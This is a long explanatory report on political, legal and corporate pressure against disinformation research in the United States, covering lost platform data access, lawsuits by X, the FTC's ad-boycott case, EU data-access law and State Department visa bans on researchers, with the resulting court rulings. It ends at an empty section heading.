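In *The Global Decline of Research Communications in the Disinformation Field*, Shultz (2025) tried to measure the chilling effect by counting X posts by universities and journals. He collected 507 posts published between June 27, 2024 and June 30, 2025 that contained at least one of eight keywords, including "misinformation", "propaganda", "content moderation" and "polarization". Public universities in the United States wrote 63 of them, private US universities wrote 122, and foreign universities and academic journals wrote the rest. Shultz left out centers that study only disinformation because he wanted to see whether institutions with other subjects to discuss would drop this one.

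He then fitted a statistical model to the daily number of posts, looking for a sudden change on November 5, 2024, the day of the presidential election. The number from American universities fell immediately to between 17 and 23 percent of its earlier level. The numbers from foreign universities and journals fell less. Posts containing medical words such as "cancer" and "diabetes" showed no such break, and American universities posted almost twice as many of them after the election, so the universities are unlikely to have simply stopped using X.

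The election itself may explain much of this large drop. Universities have more reason to promote research on propaganda and polarization in the weeks before a vote, and interest falls afterward. Interest in cancer doesn't follow elections, so comparing these posts with medical ones can't rule this out. A comparison with the months around the 2020 election would have been more informative. The sample is also small. The American universities' 185 posts amount to about one every two days across all the accounts in the study, so a few busy press officers could change the result.

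The drop came five months before NSF began cancelling grants, so the timing fits fear better than a loss of funding. Shultz also writes that NSF cancelled "hundreds" of grants on misinformation and disinformation, well above Bainbridge's 68.

Even if universities went quiet out of caution, their scholars may have kept working. A press office can stop promoting a study without anyone cancelling it, and an article published in 2025 may report work that NSF paid for in 2022. Between 2020 and August 2024, before the cuts, scholars published nearly 9,000 articles with "misinformation" in the title, abstract or keywords, according to the National Academies. A fall in that number over the next few years would be better evidence of a decline in research than a fall in posts, though it could also reflect the loss of data from X.

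### New names for old subjects

Renaming complicates any such count. At the National Cancer Institute, Chou and her colleagues replaced or deleted words and suggested that applicants "realign" their proposals to avoid breaking unwritten rules. If a scholar studies the same rumors under the title "health communication", the research continues but no longer appears in a search for "misinformation", so counts based on that word will exaggerate the decline after 2025. Chou also warns that researchers who delete words now may later change the aims of their studies.

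Other scholars change subjects, and some did so before funders were involved. *I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job* (Doerfler, Forte and colleagues, 2021) draws on the lead author's interviews with 17 academics, journalists and activists who had faced online harassment because of their work. Two of them, a doctoral student and a postdoctoral researcher at the time, later became professors and deliberately avoided the kind of work that had drawn the attacks. A computer science professor had waited for tenure and a full professorship before taking on risky subjects. The sample is small and was selected from people who had been harassed, so it cannot show how common such choices are, but it suggests that young researchers are the first to leave risky subjects. Since 2025, those from abroad have also had to worry about their visas.

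### What happened to gun research

American research on gun violence went through a similar conflict a generation earlier. In 1993 a study funded by the CDC found that people who kept a gun at home were nearly three times as likely to be killed there as similar people who did not. The National Rifle Association accused the agency of using public money to campaign for gun control and lobbied Congress to close its injury center.

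Congress kept the center open but in 1996 added a sentence to the CDC's budget law that barred the center from using its money "to advocate or promote gun control". The sentence is known as the Dickey Amendment, after Representative Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican. Congress also took $2.6 million from the center's budget, the amount the center had spent on gun research the year before, and set it aside for work on brain injuries.

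The text did not forbid research, but nobody could say when a finding would count as advocacy, and the loss of $2.6 million was a clear warning. CDC officials stopped funding almost all research on guns, including studies the law still allowed. Many scholars moved to other subjects, and fewer students entered the field. Congress extended the restriction to NIH in a budget law for 2012. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in December 2012, President Obama told the CDC to resume the research, but Congress refused to fund it.

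Other funders filled part of the gap. California paid for a research center at the University of California, Davis, in 2016, and a foundation created by John and Laura Arnold committed $20 million to gun research in 2018. Dickey had changed his mind by 2012 and publicly called for the research to resume. In March 2018, a month after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Congress stated in a report accompanying a spending law that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence. Federal money returned after 23 years in December 2019, when Congress provided $25 million, divided equally between the CDC and NIH.

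Congress imposed the Dickey Amendment on gun research and renewed it every year, whereas a new president could withdraw NSF's policy on misinformation in a day. Funding for misinformation research could therefore recover faster, but that would not bring back scholars who had found other work. Both agencies stopped funding much more than the formal prohibition covered. As written, the Dickey Amendment barred only advocacy, and Trump's order barred only support for unconstitutional restrictions on speech. Congress never repealed the amendment, and its wording was unchanged when the CDC started funding gun research again in 2020.

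## Company lawsuits and the loss of platform data

Politicians could cut a lab's funding, but the platforms controlled its data and could sue researchers. In 2021, while Democrats held the White House and both houses of Congress, Facebook shut out a group of academics and gave a reason unrelated to party politics. Commercial and political pressure became harder to separate after Elon Musk bought Twitter (later renamed X) in 2022. His company sued groups that had criticized it, and from 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, investigated one of those groups and several similar ones.

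### Facebook and the New York University ad study

Facebook's public library of political ads did not show in detail how advertisers had chosen their audiences. To find out, a team led by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University (NYU) asked volunteers to install Ad Observer, a browser extension. It copied the ads Facebook showed each volunteer, along with targeting information that normally only that user could see, according to FuJo's *Facebook suspends researchers' personal accounts* (2021). The team put the material in a public database.

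In August 2021 Facebook disabled the team's accounts and its access to the platform. Clark (2021) gave the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*. He wrote that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems, broke its rule against scraping (the automated copying of data from web pages), and collected data about people who had never installed it. Facebook had warned the team in the summer of 2020 and sent a formal letter that October. It later offered the researchers its own data on the targeting of 2020 election ads, which they declined. Clark added that Facebook was following a privacy program required by an FTC order.

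According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, McCoy replied that the "users" who had not consented were advertisers, who had agreed to make their ads public. Marshall Erwin of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, wrote that Facebook's privacy claims "simply do not hold water" (Flux, 2021). An FTC official told Facebook that the order did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research.

Facebook had reason to be careful, because in the Cambridge Analytica scandal an academic's app had collected data on millions of people whose friends had installed it. But the data Facebook offered could not fully replace the volunteers' data, because researchers who rely on a company's own selection can't check what it left out. Edelson and McCoy (2021), in *Facebook is obstructing our work on disinformation. Other researchers could be next*, wrote that besides the ad study, they had to suspend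 work on vaccine misinformation, distrust in elections and the Capitol riot of January 6. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research formed in 2022 in response to the case, according to Judge Boasberg's opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

### The end of cheap data

Twitter had been the easiest large platform to study. From 2021 it let approved academics download up to 10 million tweets a month for free. In February 2023, Musk's company announced that it would end free access, which Musk complained was being abused by scammers and people manipulating opinion. By mid-2023, a plan that allowed a million posts a month cost $5,000 a month, and plans for large customers reportedly started at about $42,000 a month. On the $5,000 plan, collecting the Election Integrity Partnership's 859 million tweets would have taken more than 71 years.

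Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before the presidential election. CrowdTangle was a free tool that showed which public posts on Facebook and Instagram got the most reactions and shares. Reporters and election monitors used it to spot rumors as they spread. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes some data that CrowdTangle lacked, such as the number of views a post received. But researchers have to apply for access, and Meta admits mainly academics and nonprofits, so most newsrooms were left without a replacement.

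Scholars can still run surveys, read small samples of posts, or ask volunteers to donate their data. But without bulk access, they can no longer follow a rumor across all of X within hours or estimate its share of the discussion. Coordinated accounts are also harder to study, because the pattern may appear only when researchers compare thousands of accounts.

Checking old studies has become harder too. Twitter's rules generally required scholars who shared a large dataset to publish only the tweets' identification numbers. Others could retrieve the text through Twitter's free service and repeat the analysis. A critic who suspects that a 2020 study misclassified conservative posts now has to pay for those tweets or persuade the original team to share them.

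### The dispute at Harvard

In 2022, Harvard told Joan Donovan, who led a research project on media manipulation at the Harvard Kennedy School, that her project would end. In December 2023, she alleged in a declaration sent to federal and state officials that Harvard had given in to a donor's interests and turned against her because she was working on internal Facebook documents leaked by a former employee. A charity run by Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had pledged $500 million to Harvard in December 2021 for an institute to study natural and artificial intelligence.

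Harvard denied that donors had interfered. It said that a faculty member had to lead any such project, that Donovan was staff, not faculty, and that it had failed to find a professor to take over. The charity said it had no part in her departure. Harvard also put the leaked documents in an online archive in 2023, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to suppress them.

Donovan's case rested largely on the order of events. A dean may worry about a large gift even if the donor requests nothing, so the charity's denial does not fully refute Donovan's claim. But Harvard's rule about faculty leadership could have ended the project without any pressure from Facebook. Donovan, like the Stanford Internet Observatory's staff, did not have tenure.

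### X against its critics

In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that documents hate and falsehoods on platforms. (The Secretary of State later declared CCDH's head deportable.) Kolodny reported in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out* that X accused CCDH of breaking its terms of service by scraping posts and of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. Because X sued over how CCDH had obtained its data, it did not have to prove that the findings were false, as it would have in a defamation case.

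A federal judge in California dismissed the suit on March 25, 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published the order, had joined a brief arguing that companies should not be able to use contract claims to collect damages for harm to their reputation.

X has had more success with its Texas lawsuit against Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors conservative media. In November 2023 Media Matters published a report showing ads on X from companies such as Apple and IBM next to hateful posts, and several advertisers paused their spending. X alleged that Media Matters had produced these pairings artificially, by using an account that followed only extremists and large brands and refreshing its feed until the ads appeared. If X is right, the screenshots could be real but still mislead readers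 about how often ordinary users saw such pairings.

Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the case in August 2024 and set a trial for April 2025 (Newsio, 2024). The trial did not take place then, and the two sides were still fighting over evidence in 2026. In April 2026, O'Connor's court ordered Media Matters to give X its employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*). In July, the court ordered X to produce formerly public posts that it had deleted (Mealey's, 2026, *Motions To Compel Partially Granted In X Corp. Ad Dispute*). X can also continue a defamation suit in Ireland. The Ninth Circuit lifted a California judge's block on that suit because Media Matters had waited too long to object (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*).

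*X Corp's lawsuit and Texas's investigation into Media Matters for America*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the Texas suit an attempt to impose "a financial cost on a critic". No court has yet decided whether the report was misleading, but Media Matters has already spent three years defending it.

X also sued advertisers, alleging that the World Federation of Advertisers and several large companies had organized an illegal boycott. Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the suit on March 26, 2026. She found that X had not shown the kind of harm antitrust law covers, even if it had lost revenue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026). X later gave up its claims against the federation, according to Law360's *X, Ad Group End Fight Over Alleged Ad Boycott Scheme*.

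### The FTC's case against the ad agencies

The average online ad campaign runs on 44,000 websites, too many for an advertiser to inspect. Ad agencies therefore use "brand safety" lists to keep ads away from pornography, terrorism and other material that could embarrass their clients. The *Complaint* (2026) by the FTC and eight states alleges that the six largest ad agencies stopped competing over these protections and agreed on a common minimum standard in 2018. They added misinformation to the standard in June 2022. Together, the six agencies bought about 52 percent of the advertising in the American market.

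Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors whatever their politics, and the FTC had some damaging evidence. An executive of the agencies' trade association had said publicly that on brand safety "media agencies have to put competition aside". An industry alliance had helped set the standard, and its head twice quoted a line from the film *Fight Club* about never talking about Fight Club. He also suggested widening the definition of misinformation to cover "willfully misleading" content, and gave the conservative site Breitbart as an example.

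The agencies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu settled with the FTC in April 2026 without admitting or denying wrongdoing, according to Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu*. Havas later agreed to similar terms, the FTC announced. Omnicom had accepted them in 2025 as a condition of buying Interpublic, the sixth firm. So no judge has ruled on the evidence. The dismissal of X's suit doesn't resolve the FTC's claims either, because X had to show harm to itself, while the FTC alleged harm to the agencies' clients.

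The orders ban more than collusion. According to the FTC (2025), Omnicom may not deny ads to publishers because of their political viewpoint unless an individual client expressly asks it to. The order also covers lists that reflect views on the truth of news reporting or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". An agency that decided on its own to follow such a list for all its clients would break the order, even without an agreement with a competitor. This is the weakest part of the FTC's position, because the government is limiting the use of a particular kind of opinion.

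### The demands on the groups that rate content

On May 20, 2025, the FTC also demanded records from groups it suspected of helping a boycott, including Media Matters and two organizations that rate news sites, NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index (GDI). NewsGuard is a company that two veteran journalists founded in 2018. GDI is a nonprofit that licensed a list of high-risk sites to advertising companies. Before becoming FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson wrote that NewsGuard "led collusive ad-boycotts", according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

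The FTC asked Media Matters for its budgets, its studies of online advertising, and "all data sets and code" needed to repeat them, according to the D.C. Circuit (2025). It also wanted communications with anyone who had asked the group to label content as misinformation. Media Matters sued, claiming that the FTC was retaliating for its criticism of Musk and X. To win, it had to show that its speech was protected, that the demand would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that its speech had caused the demand.

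In August 2025, a federal judge in Washington found that Media Matters would probably win its case against the Federal Trade Commission and blocked the agency's demand. The D.C. Circuit voted two to one to leave the block in place. Courts almost never stop an agency's demand before the agency tries to enforce it, according to the conservative Americans for Prosperity Foundation. Judges had earlier blocked similar investigations by the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*.

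After settling with the ad agencies, the FTC told the courts that it no longer needed the records. The outcomes below come from Bensur's *FTC Settles With Watchdog Journalism Non-Profit "Media Matters For America"* (2026), MLex's *Global Disinformation Index drops US case against FTC investigation* (2026) and the Press Freedom Tracker.

| Group | What the courts decided | How the FTC's demand ended | Source |
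|---|---|---|---|
| Media Matters | Blocked the demand in August 2025, before any final ruling | Settlement on May 4, 2026; the FTC promised not to issue a similar one | Bensur |
| GDI | No ruling | The FTC withdrew it in April 2026, and GDI dropped its suit | MLex |
| NewsGuard | Refused an injunction in April 2026 because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm | The FTC withdrew it in April 2026 | U.S. Press Freedom Tracker |

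Media Matters (2026) called its settlement a "complete and total victory". The group got what it had sued for, though each side paid its own costs. NewsGuard continued its case because the orders against the agencies still kept customers away. In June 2026 it asked an appeals court to overturn the refusal, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026).

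GDI lost the most. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reported that, by GDI's own account, its funding fell by about $1 million after November 2024 and its staff shrank from 22 to four. GDI stopped publishing its list for fear of further retaliation, and the list was already gone when the FTC withdrew its demand after eleven months. GDI still publishes research, including an April 2026 report on how harmful content makes money in Germany.

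### Did the ratings cost conservative outlets money?

The FTC's complaint links the new misinformation standard to "dramatic declines" in ad sales at conservative publishers. In *Global Disinformation Index removes funders from website* (2024), the British opinion site UnHerd objected that the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) penalized anything it considered part of an "adversarial narrative", whether or not it was false. UnHerd also reported that GDI had removed the names of funders connected with the American and British governments from its website. Public funding made this objection more serious, because officials could appear to be paying for a list that cut off their critics' income. Newsmax, a conservative network with a low NewsGuard score, lobbied officials to act against NewsGuard.

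The ratings groups answer that they sell opinions and that their customers make the decisions. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) stressed in its *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2025) that it neither bought nor sold ads and that subscribers could ignore its list. NewsGuard said in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that it scores sites from 0 to 100 on nine published criteria, such as whether they correct errors and disclose their owners. It asks outlets for comment before publishing a score. Fox News scored higher than MSNBC, and Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low score, sued NewsGuard for defamation and lost. The fairness of the scores is a separate question from whether the government may punish a company for publishing them.

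Neither side has shown how much the ratings affected ad sales. A publisher's ad sales can fall for many reasons, including a loss of visitors from Facebook, so the timing of the declines proves little. But NewsGuard can hardly claim its ratings have no effect, since it sells lists to advertisers who want to avoid certain sites. After the April settlements, NewsGuard said it did not work with the agencies that had signed, according to MediaPost's *FTC*. That may be true now, but in 2022 Publicis told its competitors that NewsGuard helped identify misinformation sites and that clients could use it through the agency's exclusion list.

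### Measuring content and campaigning against it

The NYU team collected ads and published what it found. CCDH also documented what appeared on platforms, but then pressed advertisers and the companies to act on its findings. Media Matters ran a petition urging advertisers to "Drop Fox". These campaigns are lawful, and Americans of every political view have organized boycotts. Readers still have reason to look harder at the measurements, because a group that wants advertisers to leave a platform benefits from finding the most alarming examples. One ad beside a neo-Nazi post shows that the platform's safeguards can fail, but estimating how often they fail requires a representative sample of what users see, which most outsiders cannot afford at X's current prices.

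The work of the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) falls somewhere in between. GDI told the FTC that it helped subscribers "without dictating or influencing advertising placements", but it states on its website that its main mission is to "disrupt the business model of online disinformation". A list can only do that if it changes where ads appear. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, FTC chairman Ferguson exploited this weakness, arguing that licensing a list to paying clients under private contracts was ordinary commerce, not journalism. GDI could have answered part of that argument by publishing the full list and the evidence behind each entry, but it would then have had less to sell.

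Avoiding campaigning does not protect researchers from companies. Facebook shut out the NYU team even though it only did research. Media Matters campaigns openly, and judges still protected it from three government investigations. A group that keeps research separate from campaigning gains credibility with people who dislike its conclusions, but it still needs data and money for lawyers.

### What European law offers researchers

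The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of the data that American platforms have withdrawn. It applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Qualified researchers, including some at nonprofits, can ask a platform for data that is already public, such as posts and how often people shared them. Since October 2025, researchers at universities and similar institutions have also been able to apply for internal data through a national regulator. They must disclose their funding, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data safe. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data unless it can justify a change to the request.

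In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to data, according to EU DisinfoLab. One of the Commission's objections was to X's ban on scraping by eligible researchers. X had sued CCDH under the same kind of rule. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine "an attack on all American tech platforms and the American people".

The right covers only research that helps people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health. An American scholar could use the law to get data for a study of how TikTok affected a German election, but not for a study of rumors about ballots in Arizona. GDI complained in April 2026 that the platforms were deciding for themselves which projects qualified.

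## Visa bans on disinformation researchers

On December 23, 2025, less than three weeks after the European Commission fined X, Secretary of State Marco Rubio barred five Europeans from the United States. He accused them of having "led organized efforts to coerce American platforms" to suppress views they opposed. One was a former European official, and the other four helped lead nonprofits that study or fight online abuse and falsehoods. One of the four, Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), was already living in Washington with his American wife and child. A federal judge suspended the policy behind the bans in July 2026, but Ahmed lost his case two months later.

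### What immigration law allows

Two provisions of the Immigration and Nationality Act let the government bar or deport noncitizens on foreign policy grounds, even if they have committed no crime. It can refuse someone entry if the Secretary of State has "reasonable ground to believe" that the person's arrival or planned activities would have potentially serious adverse consequences for American foreign policy. It can also deport a noncitizen, even a permanent resident, if the Secretary decides that the person's presence or activities would have such consequences.

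Congress added a protection for speech that normally bars the Secretary from excluding or deporting people for beliefs, statements or associations that would be lawful in the United States. The Secretary can override it by personally determining that admitting the person or letting them stay would compromise a "compelling" foreign policy interest. When he excludes someone this way, he must give the person's name and the reason to four congressional committees.

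### From foreign officials to fact-checkers

In a January 2025 order, separate from the one on censorship, Trump told Rubio and other officials to recommend action against foreign nationals who had undermined Americans' constitutional rights, including free speech. On May 28 Rubio announced visa restrictions on "foreign officials" responsible for censoring protected expression in the United States. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the State Department's internal memorandum was broader, covering any foreign nationals "responsible for, or complicit in" censorship, along with their immediate families. Most of its examples still involved state power, such as threatening to arrest people for posts on American platforms, fining the companies or detaining their employees. The department first used the policy in July 2025, when it revoked the visas of a Brazilian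 Supreme Court justice and several of his colleagues and relatives over the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro.

In December the department extended the policy to private work. In a cable reportedly sent on December 2, it told consular officers how to screen applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Officers were to "thoroughly explore" applicants' résumés, LinkedIn profiles and media appearances for work on misinformation, fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, or trust and safety. They were to try to declare anyone who had done such work ineligible. The government acknowledged the cable but never released it, so the public knows its wording only from press reports. Trust and safety staff also remove scams and images of child abuse, work that neither party regards as censorship.

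The fine on X came three days later. Rubio's under secretary, Sarah Rogers, then recommended that he find two permanent residents deportable, citing the May policy. Rubio made that finding for Ahmed on December 19, without warning him, and announced the five bans on December 23. The reasons below come from the court's summary of the complaint in the later lawsuit.

| Person | Position | What the government objected to |
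|---|---|---|
| Thierry Breton | Former European Commissioner | A 2024 letter warning Elon Musk that X faced penalties under European law |
| Imran Ahmed | Head of CCDH | Reports on hate and disinformation, and campaigns aimed at advertisers and platforms |
| Clare Melford | Head of the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) | Risk ratings of news sites |
| Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg | HateAid, a German nonprofit | Helping targets of online abuse get posts removed and take legal action |

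Rubio told others doing similar work to "reverse course", and the department said it was "ready and willing to expand" the list. A few weeks later, in its strategic plan for 2026 to 2030, it promised to fight censorship of Americans with "visa and financial sanctions".

### The government's reasons

A foreign regulator can fine an American company until it changes its rules, and a company that does so to satisfy the European Union may apply the new rules in the United States too. The First Amendment doesn't bind the regulator, and Americans can't vote it out of office. The State Department has few direct ways to respond, and one is to refuse visas to the regulator's officials. The judge who later suspended the policy agreed that the government has a legitimate interest in protecting Americans from such officials.

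The fine on X is a weak example of the problem, since the Commission fined the company for breaking transparency rules, including the rule on researchers' access to data. The State Department had also reportedly looked into whether Europeans were using the Digital Services Act to censor Americans, and found "no evidence" that EU member states were. That finding does not fully answer Rubio, though, because it covers national governments and the fine came from the Commission.

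This reasoning is much harder to apply to the nonprofits. Ahmed and Melford can publish reports and try to persuade advertisers, but they cannot fine or arrest anyone. GDI once had funders connected with the British government, which critics could call a foreign link, but a grant does not give its recipient a government's powers. In court, the US government's lawyer said that the policy applied only to people involved in foreign governments' censorship, and that someone who merely advocated content moderation "has nothing to fear". When the judge asked how the people on Rubio's list fitted that description, the lawyer replied that the government did not have the full records and that it would be unfair to judge the policy by those five cases.

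### Who sued, and what members stopped doing

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, formed after Facebook shut out the New York University team, has about 500 individual and organizational members in 47 countries. CCDH and GDI are members. On March 9, 2026, the coalition sued Rubio, the Homeland Security Secretary and the Attorney General, with lawyers from the Knight First Amendment Institute and the nonprofit Protect Democracy. It argued that the policy had damaged its own work by frightening its members.

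Its main evidence was a set of sworn statements. The docket of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia lists witnesses including Melford, Brandi Geurkink of the coalition, the researcher Emma Briant and an anonymous "Member A". Briant, a British visiting professor at Notre Dame, said that she censored her writing and speeches and considered the risk of detention even when deciding on invitations within the United States. Member A had given up international travel, including a trip to the coalition's 2025 summit in Berlin, and now helped with the coalition's advocacy only behind the scenes.

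Geurkink described the effects on the coalition as a whole:

- Noncitizen members refused to put their names to its report on the state of the field, and it could find nobody willing to discuss the policy in public.
- Several members asked it to take their names off its website and stopped attending meetings.
- At the events that still took place, many no longer signed in or kept notes of their shared work.
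- The coalition stopped holding events in the United States and split its annual summit in two, one abroad and one in the United States, so that nobody had to cross a border. The second event will cost tens of thousands of dollars that the coalition would otherwise have spent on staff.
- Staff who were busy answering members' fears dropped a planned series of workshops on getting access to data.

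This is stronger evidence of a chilling effect than Shultz's count of universities' posts on X, because the witnesses swore to what they had stopped doing and why. It does not show how common the fear was, since the statements refer to "some" or "several" members and nobody surveyed all 500. Geurkink also had an interest in the outcome. Noncitizens had other reasons to avoid airports in 2025, when the administration was trying to deport permanent residents who had joined pro-Palestinian protests. Some of the caution would probably remain without this policy, although Member A expected to be much more willing to work with the coalition publicly if it ended.

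### The government's attempts to stop the suit

The government argued first that there was no single policy to challenge, because the May memorandum concerned only visas and Rubio had decided Ahmed's case separately. Chief Judge Boasberg rejected this mainly because officials had described the decision differently at the time. Rubio had written that it was based on the "same foreign policy objectives" as the May announcement, and Rogers had told Congress that Ahmed was "one of the targets of our recent 3C sanctions policy". ("3C" is the department's name for the exclusion provision.) The government's lawyer could answer only that the decision rested on the policy's objectives but not on the policy.

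The government next objected that the coalition lacked standing, the problem that had defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy*. It argued that the coalition's members had chosen to stay home and that their fear was subjective. Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026) reported in May that the government wanted the suit thrown out for lack of injury. Boasberg conceded that the point about members' choices had "some force". But he held that an organization can sue over harm that follows from other people's predictable reactions, and cited the census case that Justice Alito had relied on in his *Murthy* dissent. The harm was also easier to trace to officials than in *Murthy*, since the Secretary had publicly named the leaders of two member organizations and threatened people who did the same work.

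Finally, the government argued that the case was in the wrong court. Congress has sent most deportation disputes to immigration judges and then to a federal appeals court, and it has barred most courts from reviewing visa cancellations. Boasberg read those limits as applying to noncitizens who challenge their own cases. The coalition has no visa and cannot be deported, so it would never get a hearing before an immigration judge. If its members avoided deportation proceedings by keeping quiet, there would be no deportation case in which a court could consider whether the policy was lawful.

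### Why the judge found viewpoint discrimination likely

On July 14, 2026, Boasberg ruled that the policy probably violated the First Amendment. He reasoned that foreign researchers could reasonably fear losing their visas if they wanted platforms to label more falsehoods or share more data, but not if they wanted platforms to remove less. The government replied that it was regulating conduct, namely censorship, but what it cited against the nonprofit leaders was mostly reports, ratings, interviews and petitions. Boasberg wrote that these were still speech, even if the government called them "censorship".

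Boasberg also considered how much courts should defer to the president on immigration. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld Trump's ban on travelers from several countries under a lenient test, partly because the ban was neutral on its face and followed a worldwide review of how governments shared information. He found that the visa policy had neither feature. He also noted that it affected people already living in the country and an American organization, both of which have stronger claims than a foreigner asking to enter for the first time.

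Because the coalition challenged the policy as a whole, it had to show that the policy's unconstitutional uses were substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Boasberg counted as legitimate its use against foreign officials who use state power against American platforms, and said that at least the Brazilian case fitted that description. He called Breton "at most a closer case", because Breton wrote to Musk while in office but had left by the time of the ban. He counted as unconstitutional the policy's use against the four nonprofit leaders, and the cable, which applied to every H-1B applicant with the kind of work experience it targeted.

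An appeals court could question this comparison because the public record contains so few cases. The comparison would look different if the department had refused visas to many foreign censors without announcing it. But the government was best placed to produce such evidence, and Boasberg found little of it in the record. He did not decide whether the policy was also too vague or amounted to coercion.

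### What the stay covers

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *Plaintiff's Motion for Section 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* asked for two kinds of temporary protection, a stay and an injunction, and Boasberg granted only the stay. An injunction orders officials to do or stop doing something, and Congress has sharply limited injunctions against the deportation laws. A stay suspends the policy itself while the case continues. Three weeks earlier, the appeals court above Boasberg had ruled that the limits on injunctions do not apply to stays. For similar reasons, this stay protects researchers outside the coalition as well as its members.

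Boasberg found only that the coalition was likely to win, so his ruling is not final. "This case is not over," Nicole Schneidman of Protect Democracy said in a statement published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

The two sides soon disagreed about what the stay covered, and in August the coalition asked Boasberg to clarify it. He granted part of the request on October 1 and asked for more argument about the rest. On November 4 he agreed with the coalition that the stay also covers a passage identified on the court's docket only as "paragraph 8". The filings that the Knight Institute had posted by mid-November did not include an appeal.

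### Ahmed's separate case

Ahmed could not wait for the coalition's lawsuit, so he sued in New York as soon as Rubio announced the bans. He was born in Manchester and had moved to the United States in 2021, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025), and X had already sued his organization over its research. His lawyers told the court that he faced the "imminent prospect of unconstitutional arrest", according to Reuters' *US Judge halts detention of anti-disinformation campaigner Imran Ahmed* (2025). On Christmas Day, Judge Vernon Broderick temporarily barred the government from arresting or detaining him, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Feds From Detaining Hate Speech Researcher*.

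The case then went to Judge Loretta Preska, who doubted from the start that it belonged in her court. In January she told both sides to come prepared to discuss her jurisdiction and how long Ahmed intended to be in New York, according to docket text published by Inner City Press (2026).

The case of another permanent resident, Mohsen Mahdawi, probably decided the question. Immigration agents arrested Mahdawi, a pro-Palestinian activist at Columbia University, at his citizenship interview in Vermont, and a federal judge there released him. On July 21, 2026, a week after Boasberg's ruling, the Second Circuit held that the Vermont judge had no jurisdiction and that the dispute belonged in immigration court (Sundaram, 2026, *Appeals court overturns ruling releasing ex-Columbia student activist from ICE detention*). The Second Circuit's decisions also bind federal judges in New York.

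Preska dismissed Ahmed's suit on September 8. She wrote that he "very well may have valid causes of action" but that a recent Second Circuit ruling prevented her from hearing them (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). She was not persuaded by Rubio's reasons, and observed that he had invoked freedom of expression "without a hint of irony" to make a man deportable for his advocacy (quoted in Sarah K, 2026, *We will not be silenced*, a post on CCDH's website). Ahmed's choice of court may have mattered, because the Second Circuit's ruling would not have bound a judge in Washington, where he lives, though such a judge might have reached the same result.

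Preska kept the order against detention in force for five more business days so that Ahmed could appeal, and he asked her to extend it further. He was apparently still free in early October, when CCDH announced that its chief executive had testified before the New York City Council, according to Newsroom America (2026). The Supreme Court may settle where people in Ahmed's position can sue. Mahmoud Khalil, another Columbia activist, lost on similar grounds in the Third Circuit, and in July he got more time to ask the justices to hear his case, according to the Supreme Court docket in *Mahmoud Khalil, Applicant v. Donald J. Trump* (2026).

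An organization persuaded a court to consider whether the policy was constitutional, even though the group itself cannot be deported. The man whom Rubio had found deportable under the policy sued separately but could not get a ruling on that question.

### What the stay cannot restore

While the stay lasts, consular officers may not refuse a visa because of the policy, and the government may not use it to start new deportations. A fact-checker from India applying for a job at an American platform, or a German scholar in Boston going to a conference in Berlin, has less reason to fear this particular policy.

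But Boasberg did not order the government to admit anyone, and he did not decide whether it may exclude or deport any of the five people on Rubio's list. He also refused to forbid retaliation against people who had helped with the lawsuit. The coalition had asked for notice before the government took certain steps against its members, and he thought that would require him to permanently supervise decisions whose motives are hard to prove. He left the coalition free to ask again if a more concrete threat appeared. For now, a witness who fears a tax inquiry or a visa refusal on some other ground has only the ordinary protections of the law.

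A judge also cannot restore the work that members have already given up, including contributions to the coalition's report, workshops and unrecorded conversations. A few members had made plans to leave the country, and American citizens lost foreign colleagues from shared projects. Because the stay is temporary, a foreign student choosing a dissertation topic still doesn't know whether it will be safe to have "content moderation" on a résumé in five years.

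## Was the research politically biased?

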